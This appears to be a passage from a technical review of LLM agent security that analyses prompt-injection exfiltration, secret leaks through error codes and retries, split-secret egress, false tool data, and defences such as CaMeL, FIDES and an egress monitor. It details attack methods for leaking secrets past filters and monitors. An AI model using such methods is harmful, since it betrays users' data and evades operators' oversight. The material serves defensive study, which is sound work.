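Many valuable secrets are much shorter than an encryption key. A four-digit PIN has 10,000 possible values, so 14 yes-or-no signals are enough to identify it. A single signal can reveal whether a patient has a particular diagnosis. A limit on the number of calls therefore protects keys much better than it protects short private facts.

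#### Retry limits and error codes

Suppose a compromised tool can read a secret but has no network access of its own. The agent tries a call up to three times and stops when one attempt succeeds. By choosing which attempts fail, the tool can signal the secret to an observer who sees the outcome of each attempt.

If the observer sees only success or failure, there are four possible histories: success on the first, second or third attempt, or no success at all. Four histories carry at most two bits. If the observer can also distinguish seven error codes, the number of histories is

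1 + 7 + 7² + 7³ = 400

which carries about 8.6 bits. Merging the seven codes into one generic error therefore cuts the maximum leak per task from 8.6 bits to 2. Sending a 128-bit key would then take at least 64 tasks instead of 15.

However, an agent that handles a hundred tasks a day could leak the whole key within a day. A retry limit that resets with every task limits only how fast the key leaks. To limit the total amount leaked, an operator would have to count failures across tasks and replace the key before the count gets too high.

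How much error codes can leak depends on how many of them the observer can tell apart, which may differ from how many the agent receives. An operator can give the agent the detailed error it needs to recover and show only a generic failure on a public status page or in a shared log.

Counting error codes is of little use if the observer can read free text. Twenty random letters in an error reference number can carry 94 bits, as much as 94 success-or-failure signals. Delays can also add distinguishable outcomes, since a tool that can fail either quickly or slowly effectively turns one error code into two.

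### How reliable small signals are in practice

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have measured end to end a leak encoded in errors. Such a study would give an agent a secret, make its failures depend on that secret, and count the bits an observer recovered. The closest measurements are of small signals in web browsing.

Liang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, tested whether a website can learn about a user's private request from the links an agent opens. The website offers several references on different subjects, each at its own address. An agent researching childhood immunity opens the one on immunity, and the attacker sees only which address the agent requested. The researchers first compared six kinds of signal, each used to identify one subject out of four. The last column uses the formula for flipped signals to estimate how much information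 remains despite the errors.

| Signal | Correct subject identified (%) | Bits received wrongly (%) | Usable bits per bit sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which address the agent requests | 93.8 | 3.6 | 0.78 |
| Whether a request arrives | 89.6 | 6.2 | 0.66 |
| Number of requests | 73.5 | 16.8 | 0.35 |
| Size of the download | 62.4 | 22.7 | 0.23 |
| Order of requests | 67.9 | 20.4 | 0.27 |
| Delay before a request | 58.6 | 26.1 | 0.17 |

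These figures cover only the trials in which some signal appeared. That was at least 87% of trials for every kind of signal except download size, for which it was 41.5%. The estimates also assume that errors occur at random.

Whether a request is made is the signal most similar to success or failure. At the measured error rate, leaking a 128-bit secret would take at least about 193 such signals, compared with about 745 if the attacker relied on delays. The 10% error rate in the earlier calculation is therefore realistic for an agent, though somewhat pessimistic for this kind of signal.

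Adding more options did not always increase the leak. When the number of subjects rose from 4 to 16, the share identified correctly fell from 93.8% to 50%, because the agent sometimes misjudged which subject fitted best. If the mistakes were spread evenly, the information per choice would fall from about 1.6 bits to 1.0, even though the theoretical maximum doubled from two bits to four. Software-generated error codes don't have this weakness, so adding more of them would increase the leak more predictably.

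Liang and colleagues then built a full attack, SNOOP, which begins with broad subjects and offers narrower ones after each choice. They tested it on four agents with three models each. With 500 questions from the Stack Exchange websites, the attack obtained a usable series of choices for 94%. For these, it recovered the main concepts with an average F1 score of 0.89, where 1 means the attacker found every concept and added no wrong ones. It needed about 6.5 choices per question. When they replaced the agent's choices with random ones in one configuration, the score fell from 0.81 to 0.10, so the information came from the choices.

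Four existing defences hardly reduced the leak. One of them, Fides, uses information-flow control, which labels data by origin and secrecy and blocks forbidden transfers, but it lowered the score only from 0.89 to 0.87. The agent never sent private text, and opening a relevant page was a legitimate part of its task. A failure that depends on a secret could be equally hard to block, because a missing request contains no data to label.

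The researchers had more success by fetching every linked page before the agent chooses, so that the visible requests no longer depend on the private question. This cut the score to 0.39 but required 4.3 times as many page downloads. The equivalent for errors would be to make the same visible calls whether or not a private step had failed.

### Splitting a secret over several requests

An attacker who can get data into a call's arguments can leak it much faster than one who can signal only through whether calls succeed or fail. Four characters of text can carry 24 bits if each character has 64 possible values. Splitting a secret into such pieces is slower than sending it all at once, but no single request contains the whole secret.

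In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues tested this in February 2026 on an agent running a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B. A user asked the agent to summarise a web page that contained instructions to send a secret from the agent's context to an outside address, either whole or in four pieces. The researchers varied where on the page the instructions appeared and whether the agent reached the page directly or through redirects, and ran each of the 16 combinations 30 times. All the leaks went through ordinary web requests, and none depended on an error.

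The agent contacted the attacker's address in 423 of the 480 runs (88.1%), including 238 of the 240 runs where the instructions asked for the whole secret and 185 of the 240 where they asked for pieces of it. It never contacted the address in 120 further runs with harmless pages. In 95% of the successful attacks, the agent's final answer showed no sign of the leak, so checking only that answer would have missed it.

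The evidence on splitting the secret across requests is less clear. The first request contained recognisable sensitive data in 96.7% of runs where the agent was meant to send the whole secret at once, and in 26.3% of runs where it was meant to send the secret in pieces. Lan and colleagues present this as a 73% reduction in what a single request reveals. But their measure was supposed to count any piece of the secret, so the lower figure may be partly due to the agent failing to send the data correctly. They do not report how often all four pieces arrived.

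Another of their figures can't be right as defined. They report that 15.8% of split runs had sensitive data somewhere in the first three requests, which is lower than the share for the first request alone. The experiment shows that a small model will often start to send a secret in pieces, but not how often the attacker gets the whole secret.

The researchers also tested defences, but only against instructions to send the whole secret. A strongly worded warning in the system prompt reduced the share of runs with a leak from 100% to 66.7%, and marking the page as untrusted made no difference. Three other defences each stopped every leak: a list of permitted addresses, a filter that looked for words such as "password" in the requested address, and a filter that looked for random-looking strings. The two filters might do worse if the secret were sent in pieces, because a four-character fragment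 may contain no telltale word and be too short to look random. The filter for random-looking strings ignored any value of ten characters or fewer.

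## Limiting what tool results and errors can do

A malicious tool server can return false prices that contain no instruction, and can draw out secrets in pieces too small for a filter to recognise. An operator can prepare for both attacks by limiting what the agent may do with any tool result, whether or not anybody recognises the attack. Such limits may also work better against attackers who study them. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that attacks on defences that rely on the model or a filter almost never succeeded at first, but succeeded more than 90% of the time once attackers adapted. Against a defence that worked outside the model, the success rate was 4.2% before adaptation and 2.6% after, although this was a small test.

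### How CaMeL and FIDES work

CaMeL and Microsoft's FIDES, both from 2025, apply information-flow control to agents. They label data by origin and secrecy, and check the labels before the agent acts. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) introduced FIDES.

FIDES gives every value two labels, one for whether it comes from a trusted source and one for who may read it. When the agent combines values, the result counts as trusted only if all of them were, and only people who may read all of them may read the result. If Ann, Ben and Carla may read one document, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both.

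CaMeL fixes the agent's plan before the agent reads any untrusted data. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe the steps:

1. A planning model reads the user's request and the tool descriptions, and writes a short Python program with all the tool calls and branches that the task may need.
2. An interpreter runs the program and stores tool results in variables. The planning model never sees their contents.
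3. If the program needs something from free text, such as a date in an email, a second model extracts it. This model has no tools, so an instruction hidden in the email cannot make it act.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels on the arguments against a policy. For example, the policy may forbid emailing private data to someone who has no right to read it.

Untrusted data can still decide which of the planned branches the program takes, but cannot add a new one.

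FIDES lets the planning model choose one step at a time. When a tool returns data less trusted than the conversation so far, FIDES stores the data in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to another tool without reading the contents, or have an isolated model answer a question about them. It can also open the variable, but then the whole conversation counts as untrusted, and the policy may block later actions.

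Developers can limit the isolated model's answer to yes or no, or to an option from a fixed list. A policy may let the agent act on a yes-or-no answer from untrusted data because the answer carries only one bit, which is too little to contain an injected instruction. For example, the agent can learn that an email asks for a meeting without reading it.

#### How they treat errors

When a CaMeL program fails, the planning model writes a new one. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) point out in *The LLMbda Calculus* that this retry loop runs outside the interpreter that tracks labels. Each attempt therefore starts with clean labels, even though it depends on error messages from the previous attempt. CaMeL censors those messages, which reduces the risk but gives no formal guarantee.

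When FIDES blocks a call, it reports this to the planning model, which can try another approach. An error from an untrusted server would presumably get the same label as any other untrusted result, so the planning model would receive only a variable name. It could then have the isolated model choose the cause from a fixed list of five known causes, and a request hidden in the error message would never reach the planning model. Costa and colleagues did not use fixed-list answers in their experiments, so nobody has shown how well agents recover from errors this way.

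Garby and colleagues built Randori, an agent that writes and repairs its program in a simulated environment with trusted responses before running it on the real tools. An attacker's error message therefore cannot influence the repairs. However, somebody has to build the simulation, and it may not include every failure that occurs in real use.

None of this fully closes the exception side channel described earlier. FIDES, for instance, does not cover what an observer can infer from the order or timing of calls.

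#### What they assume about tools

Both systems treat tool descriptions as trusted. This is a serious gap because a malicious tool server writes its own descriptions, and the planning model reads them before planning. The operator also has to assign the labels. Costa and colleagues did this with small wrapper programs around each tool.

### What the rules stopped

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with simulated office, travel, banking and team-chat tasks. The next table gives their results with GPT-4o. The attack counts leave out cases the benchmark misjudged. The completion rates were measured without attacks and are simple averages over the four kinds of task.

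| Agent | Successful attacks | Tasks completed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no policy checks | 152 | 84.3 |
| Ordinary agent, policy checks | 0 | 41.9 |
| FIDES, no policy checks | 21 | 60.6 |
| FIDES, policy checks | 0 | 50.0 |

The policy checks stopped every attack with either agent. Hiding data in variables kept the conversation trusted for longer, which made the checks less disruptive.

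Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks with two models. Without policy checks, CaMeL completed 67% of tasks with one model and 71% with the other, and 5 of 622 attacks succeeded. CaMeL's fixed plan therefore provided most of the security. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attack needed a tool call that the plan would never contain. With the checks, no attack succeeded in the runs that finished, but CaMeL completed only 37.5% of tasks with each model.

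With its rules always on, Randori completed 75% of these tasks using GPT-5.2. Across three models, two of 1,296 attacks succeeded, both in the same scenario. The user asked the agent to pay a bill by following the instructions in a file, but the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. The agent therefore did what the user asked using false data. Garby and colleagues consider such attacks out of scope for information-flow control, and CaMeL's designers had excluded the same case.

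CaMeL's protection can also fail when one agent gives work to another. In a demonstration by Peters-Gill and colleagues, every agent ran CaMeL. One agent read job applications from a database that contained a planted instruction, and correctly treated the text as data. A coordinating agent then copied the text into a request to a third agent, which treated the request as coming from its user and emailed the applications to the attacker. The researchers fixed this by sending instructions and data between agents separately. On a benchmark with five models, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of cases without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent ran it separately, and 0% with the fix.

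### The cost in completed tasks

The main objection to strict rules is that agents need to read data to decide what to do. *AgentDyn* (2026) is a benchmark built around tasks in which the agent must change its plan as results arrive. *AutoDojo* (2026) cites AgentDyn's finding that CaMeL completed none of these tasks with any model. No attacks succeeded either, but this is weak evidence of security because the agent completed no tasks. *DRIFT* (2025), which presents a competing defence, identified six tasks of this kind in AgentDojo. CaMeL completed none of them and DRIFT completed 17.8%. CaMeL did almost as badly on the false-error attacks in the SIREN benchmark.

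The designers reply, among other things, that some of the lost tasks were unsafe to begin with. Many banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, and Costa and colleagues intended FIDES to block such tasks.

Another reply is that stronger models lose less performance under these defenses. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL, without any data-flow policies, on a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks. It lowered task completion by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, but by 13.4 for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. FIDES also improved with a stronger model. With OpenAI's o1 and no policy checks, it completed only 6.3% fewer tasks than an ordinary agent. The trend is encouraging, but these figures understate the full loss because neither test enforced policies.

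Designers can also add exceptions. Randori's program can declare in advance that it will accept a particular untrusted value, such as a friend's bank details from a website. Without this option, its completion rate on one model fell from 75% to 62.5%. But the two successful attacks on Randori depended on such an exception.

The rules also take time and work. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) finds that tracking labels slows agents considerably, which matters when a user is waiting. In *Operationalizing CaMeL*, Tallam and Miller (2025) estimate that an agent could take more than ten seconds if it has a second model read ten emails. They also warn that a company with hundreds of tools has to write and maintain a policy for each.

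### A false price that passes every rule

Suppose a user asks an agent to book the cheaper of two hotels for no more than $250. The Harbour Hotel costs $200 and the Park Hotel $210. The attacker runs the price server and wants to sell rooms at the Park, so the server reports the Harbour's price as $215.

A CaMeL-style agent writes its plan before it sees either price. The plan is to look up both prices, book the Harbour if it is cheaper, and otherwise book the Park. The hotel names, the dates and the card number are trusted because they come from the user. The prices are untrusted but not secret.

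| Rule | Harbour reported at $200 (true) | Harbour reported at $215 (false) |
|---|---|---|
| Every tool call must be in the plan | Pass | Pass |
| The hotel's name must come from the user | Pass | Pass |
| Only the booking service may receive the card number | Pass | Pass |
| Prices may decide between the two hotels | Pass | Pass |
| The payment must be $250 or less | Pass | Pass |
| **Outcome** | Books the Harbour for $200 | Books the Park for $210 |

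The false price has the same labels as the true one, because the labels record where a value came from, not whether it is correct. The operator could forbid untrusted prices from deciding a booking, but then the agent could not compare hotels. FIDES can reduce the server's influence to one yes-or-no answer about which hotel is cheaper, but that is enough for the attacker. A check that the bill matches the quoted price would not help either, because the server quoted the Park's price correctly.

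#### Three kinds of integrity, and a fourth

Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, separate the protections that an agent needs:

- **Instruction integrity:** every action follows from an instruction by the user, not from text that the agent read.
- **Data-flow integrity:** data go only where the rules for their origin and secrecy allow.
- **Judgment integrity:** irrelevant material in the data does not change the agent's decisions.
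- **Tool integrity:** a tool does only what its published description covers, with no hidden actions.

They rate CaMeL as fully enforcing the first two and not addressing the others. Judgment integrity is the hardest to enforce, because an agent that ranks products has to read what sellers write about them. The definition is

*J*(*q*, *d* ⊕ *δ*) = *J*(*q*, *d*)

where *J* is the agent's decision, *q* the user's request and *d* the data. The added material *δ* may be anything that leaves the correct answer unchanged. The shopping agent in AgentLAB violated this property when remarks about premium products led it to buy the more expensive shirt.

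The false hotel price does not violate judgment integrity. A price of $215 is relevant to the task, and the Park is the correct choice given that price, so an agent with perfect judgment integrity would still book the wrong hotel.

Qu and colleagues argue that the four properties together protect every stage of an agent's work. This protection covers a false price only if tool integrity includes returning true results. Their definition of tool integrity focuses on hidden actions, such as reading files or contacting undisclosed addresses, and the techniques they discuss are code analysis and sandboxing. A sandbox can stop a price tool from reading a password, but it can't check whether the price the tool returns is what the Harbour charges.

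Qu and colleagues defend their standard as an ideal to measure defences against, in reply to the objection that it is too strict for practical systems. They compare it to formal verification, which sets a standard of correctness for whole programs even though current methods are hard to apply to large ones.

### Restrictions on errors

The server writes the error text, so any restriction has to operate in the client or in a gateway between the server and the model.

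| Restriction | Blocks | Leaves open | Costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed codes instead of free text | Instructions in the message | A false code chosen to provoke a predictable reaction | Loss of specific advice |
| Redaction of secrets | Keys and passwords in known formats | Private facts in ordinary words | Occasional loss of harmless details |
| Retry limit | Long series of requests for more data | The first requests in every task | Failure of calls that need several corrections |
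| User approval | New recipients, tools or data that the user notices and rejects | Requests that seem reasonable | Interruptions |

With fixed error codes, the client gives the agent one entry from a short list, such as "rate limit reached", and keeps the original error message in a restricted log for developers.

Many agents would be less capable if they received only an error code. In Xu and Wu's tests, agents rarely recovered from a rate-limit error unless it included a correct next step. The operator can avoid much of this loss by writing a next step for each code, so that the agent gets useful advice that the attacker did not write.

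The attacker can still send a false code. For example, a false "session expired" code might lead the agent to log in again, so the operator's instruction should direct the agent to a known login service and never ask it to put a password in a tool argument.

A retry limit also reduces how much a server can learn by asking for one detail after another. In the earlier example of a woman booking a hotel near a hospital, an agent limited to one retry would have revealed the hospital but not the operation. But if the server can make the agent start a new task, the retry count may reset.

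User approval works best when the client asks only about changes that matter. The client can compare the failed call with the proposed next one and ask for approval if the agent has added personal data or a new recipient, or switched to a different tool. The user needs to see the whole input of the proposed call, but nobody has to judge whether the error was genuine.

Tallam and Miller propose three levels of approval. Reading non-sensitive data requires only a check of origin. Changes within the user's own files require a quick confirmation if they involve untrusted data. Irreversible or external actions require full checks and stronger proof of the user's identity. The aim is to avoid sending users so many requests that they approve them without reading. The proposal is sensible, but they do not test it on agents.

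### Restrictions on outgoing data

A list of permitted destinations stops an agent from sending data to an unknown address, but not to a malicious tool server that the user has installed, because that server is on the list.

Errico and colleagues cite a more basic precaution based on the "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. An attacker needs all three for this kind of leak, so an operator can prevent it by giving each agent at most two. This rules out many useful agents, including one that reads a user's calendar and books travel.

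FIDES checks whether everyone who will receive a message is allowed to read the data in it. This would stop the agent from passing a confidential medical record to a hotel. But FIDES normally treats the user's own messages as public, so if the user mentioned her surgery in her request, the rule would let the agent tell the hotel about it unless the operator had changed the label on her message.

#### An egress monitor

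Metere (2026), in *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress*, describes a monitor for data hidden in ordinary-looking messages. All outgoing text passes through it in ten stages, which do three kinds of work:

1. **Detection.** The monitor blocks known secrets and estimates how much hidden data a message could carry.
2. **Disruption.** It removes invisible characters, puts structured fields in a standard order and replaces lookalike letters. It can also have a language model rephrase the whole message, so that the sender's choice of words carries no code.
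3. **Constraint.** It delays messages or sends them at fixed intervals, so that their timing reveals less.

The monitor also keeps a budget of suspicious bits for each destination. In base64, a common way to write data as text, *n* characters can carry 6*n* bits, so a 128-bit key takes 22 characters and uses up to 132 bits of the budget. If the budget starts empty and refills at 10 bits an hour, the key takes about 13 hours to send. Splitting the key into four-character pieces would not avoid this limit, provided the monitor detects pieces that short, because it adds them up.

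Images and sound can hide far more data than text. The monitor therefore alters them slightly to destroy hidden content, unless they carry a digital signature from an approved source, such as a chart program.

In tests with fifteen ways of hiding data, the monitor reduced the hidden capacity to zero wherever it could do so without ruining the message. The exception was the average brightness of images, where it could only limit the capacity. Metere, who designed the tests, works for Enclawed, the company behind the monitor. He acknowledges that an agent can always leak one bit by choosing whether to send a message.

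The monitor is much less useful against a secret stated in plain words. The rephrasing step preserves a message's meaning, so "I'm having an operation" would still tell the hotel about the operation. Rephrasing could also damage text that must stay exact, such as a booking reference or computer code. Fixed sending times slow the agent down. Metere suggests starting with the steps that lose no information and observing the effects of the others before enforcing them.

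### Signed and pinned tools

Pinning, the fingerprint check that Fogel recommends, protects users against a server that changes its tool definitions after they have approved it. A digital signature, which the publisher creates with a private key, lets the client verify that a definition came from that publisher and that nobody altered it on the way. A malicious publisher can still sign a malicious update, so the client needs pinning as well.

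An operator can also pin the version of a locally installed package, but not the code of a remote server, which runs on someone else's machine. *MCP-DPT* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about registries, which can inspect a tool's published information but not its later behavior.

Neither method stops a server that looks honest from returning false values. The price tool can keep the same name, description and code while its database lists the Harbour at $215. If the server also signed each result, the signature would prove which server sent the price, but not that the price was right. The signature could still help an investigator afterwards, because the server's owner could not easily deny having sent the price.

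Legitimate servers also update their tools, and users who must approve every change may stop reading the requests. Errico and colleagues recommend private registries, where an organisation can review servers once for all its users. This review delays access to new tools and updates.

### Second sources and limits on irreversible actions

The agent needs another source to catch the false hotel price. If a second booking site lists the Harbour at $200, the first server's price is 7.5% too high, and the client can stop the booking. The client can wait until the agent is about to pay and then check only the prices that decided the choice, including the rejected hotel's. Checking only the chosen hotel would miss this attack, because the Park's price was correct.

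The check misses errors small enough to pass as normal differences between sites, though statistical tests over many calls can find some of these. It also fails if both sites use the same database, and it works poorly for ratings and reviews, which have no single correct value.

Where no second source exists, the operator can limit the damage. Spending limits per purchase and per month cap the possible loss. The agent can book a refundable room, which may cost more but gives the user time to notice a problem. A waiting period on bank transfers also gives the user time.

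These limits have to use records that the malicious server does not control. In *TradeTrap*, for example, a rule against putting more than 40% of the portfolio into one stock would have failed if it had relied on the false reports of the agent's holdings.

### Gaps in current defences and guidance

Rostamzadeh and colleagues checked 13 defences for MCP systems against 49 kinds of attack. They counted an attack as covered if a defence was in a position to detect, block or limit it, but did not measure how often the defence succeeded. They found that most defences scan tools before use or monitor calls as they happen. Fewer protect the network connection, the host application's control over the agent, or the process by which tools reach users. The figures are only a rough guide, partly because the text lists one defence as protecting the network connection, while the table lists three.

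The analysis also defines data tampering, in which a tool returns false prices or other data in a valid format. As Rostamzadeh and colleagues describe them, none of the 13 defences compares a returned value with an independent source, so an operator could install several and still have no protection against the false hotel price.

Official MCP guidance has a similar gap, because the schema check it recommends covers only the format of a result. The guidance also does not require the client to separate a fixed error code from the server's free text before passing an error to the model. OWASP's draft list of MCP risks has more on leaks.

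General AI standards offer less specific help. Errico and colleagues reviewed the risk management framework of NIST, the US standards institute, and the international standard ISO/IEC 42001. They found that both focus on risks from the model, such as bias, and lack specific controls for agents that choose tools and move data between systems. ISO/IEC 27090, a standard on security threats to AI, was still a draft when they wrote in November 2025.
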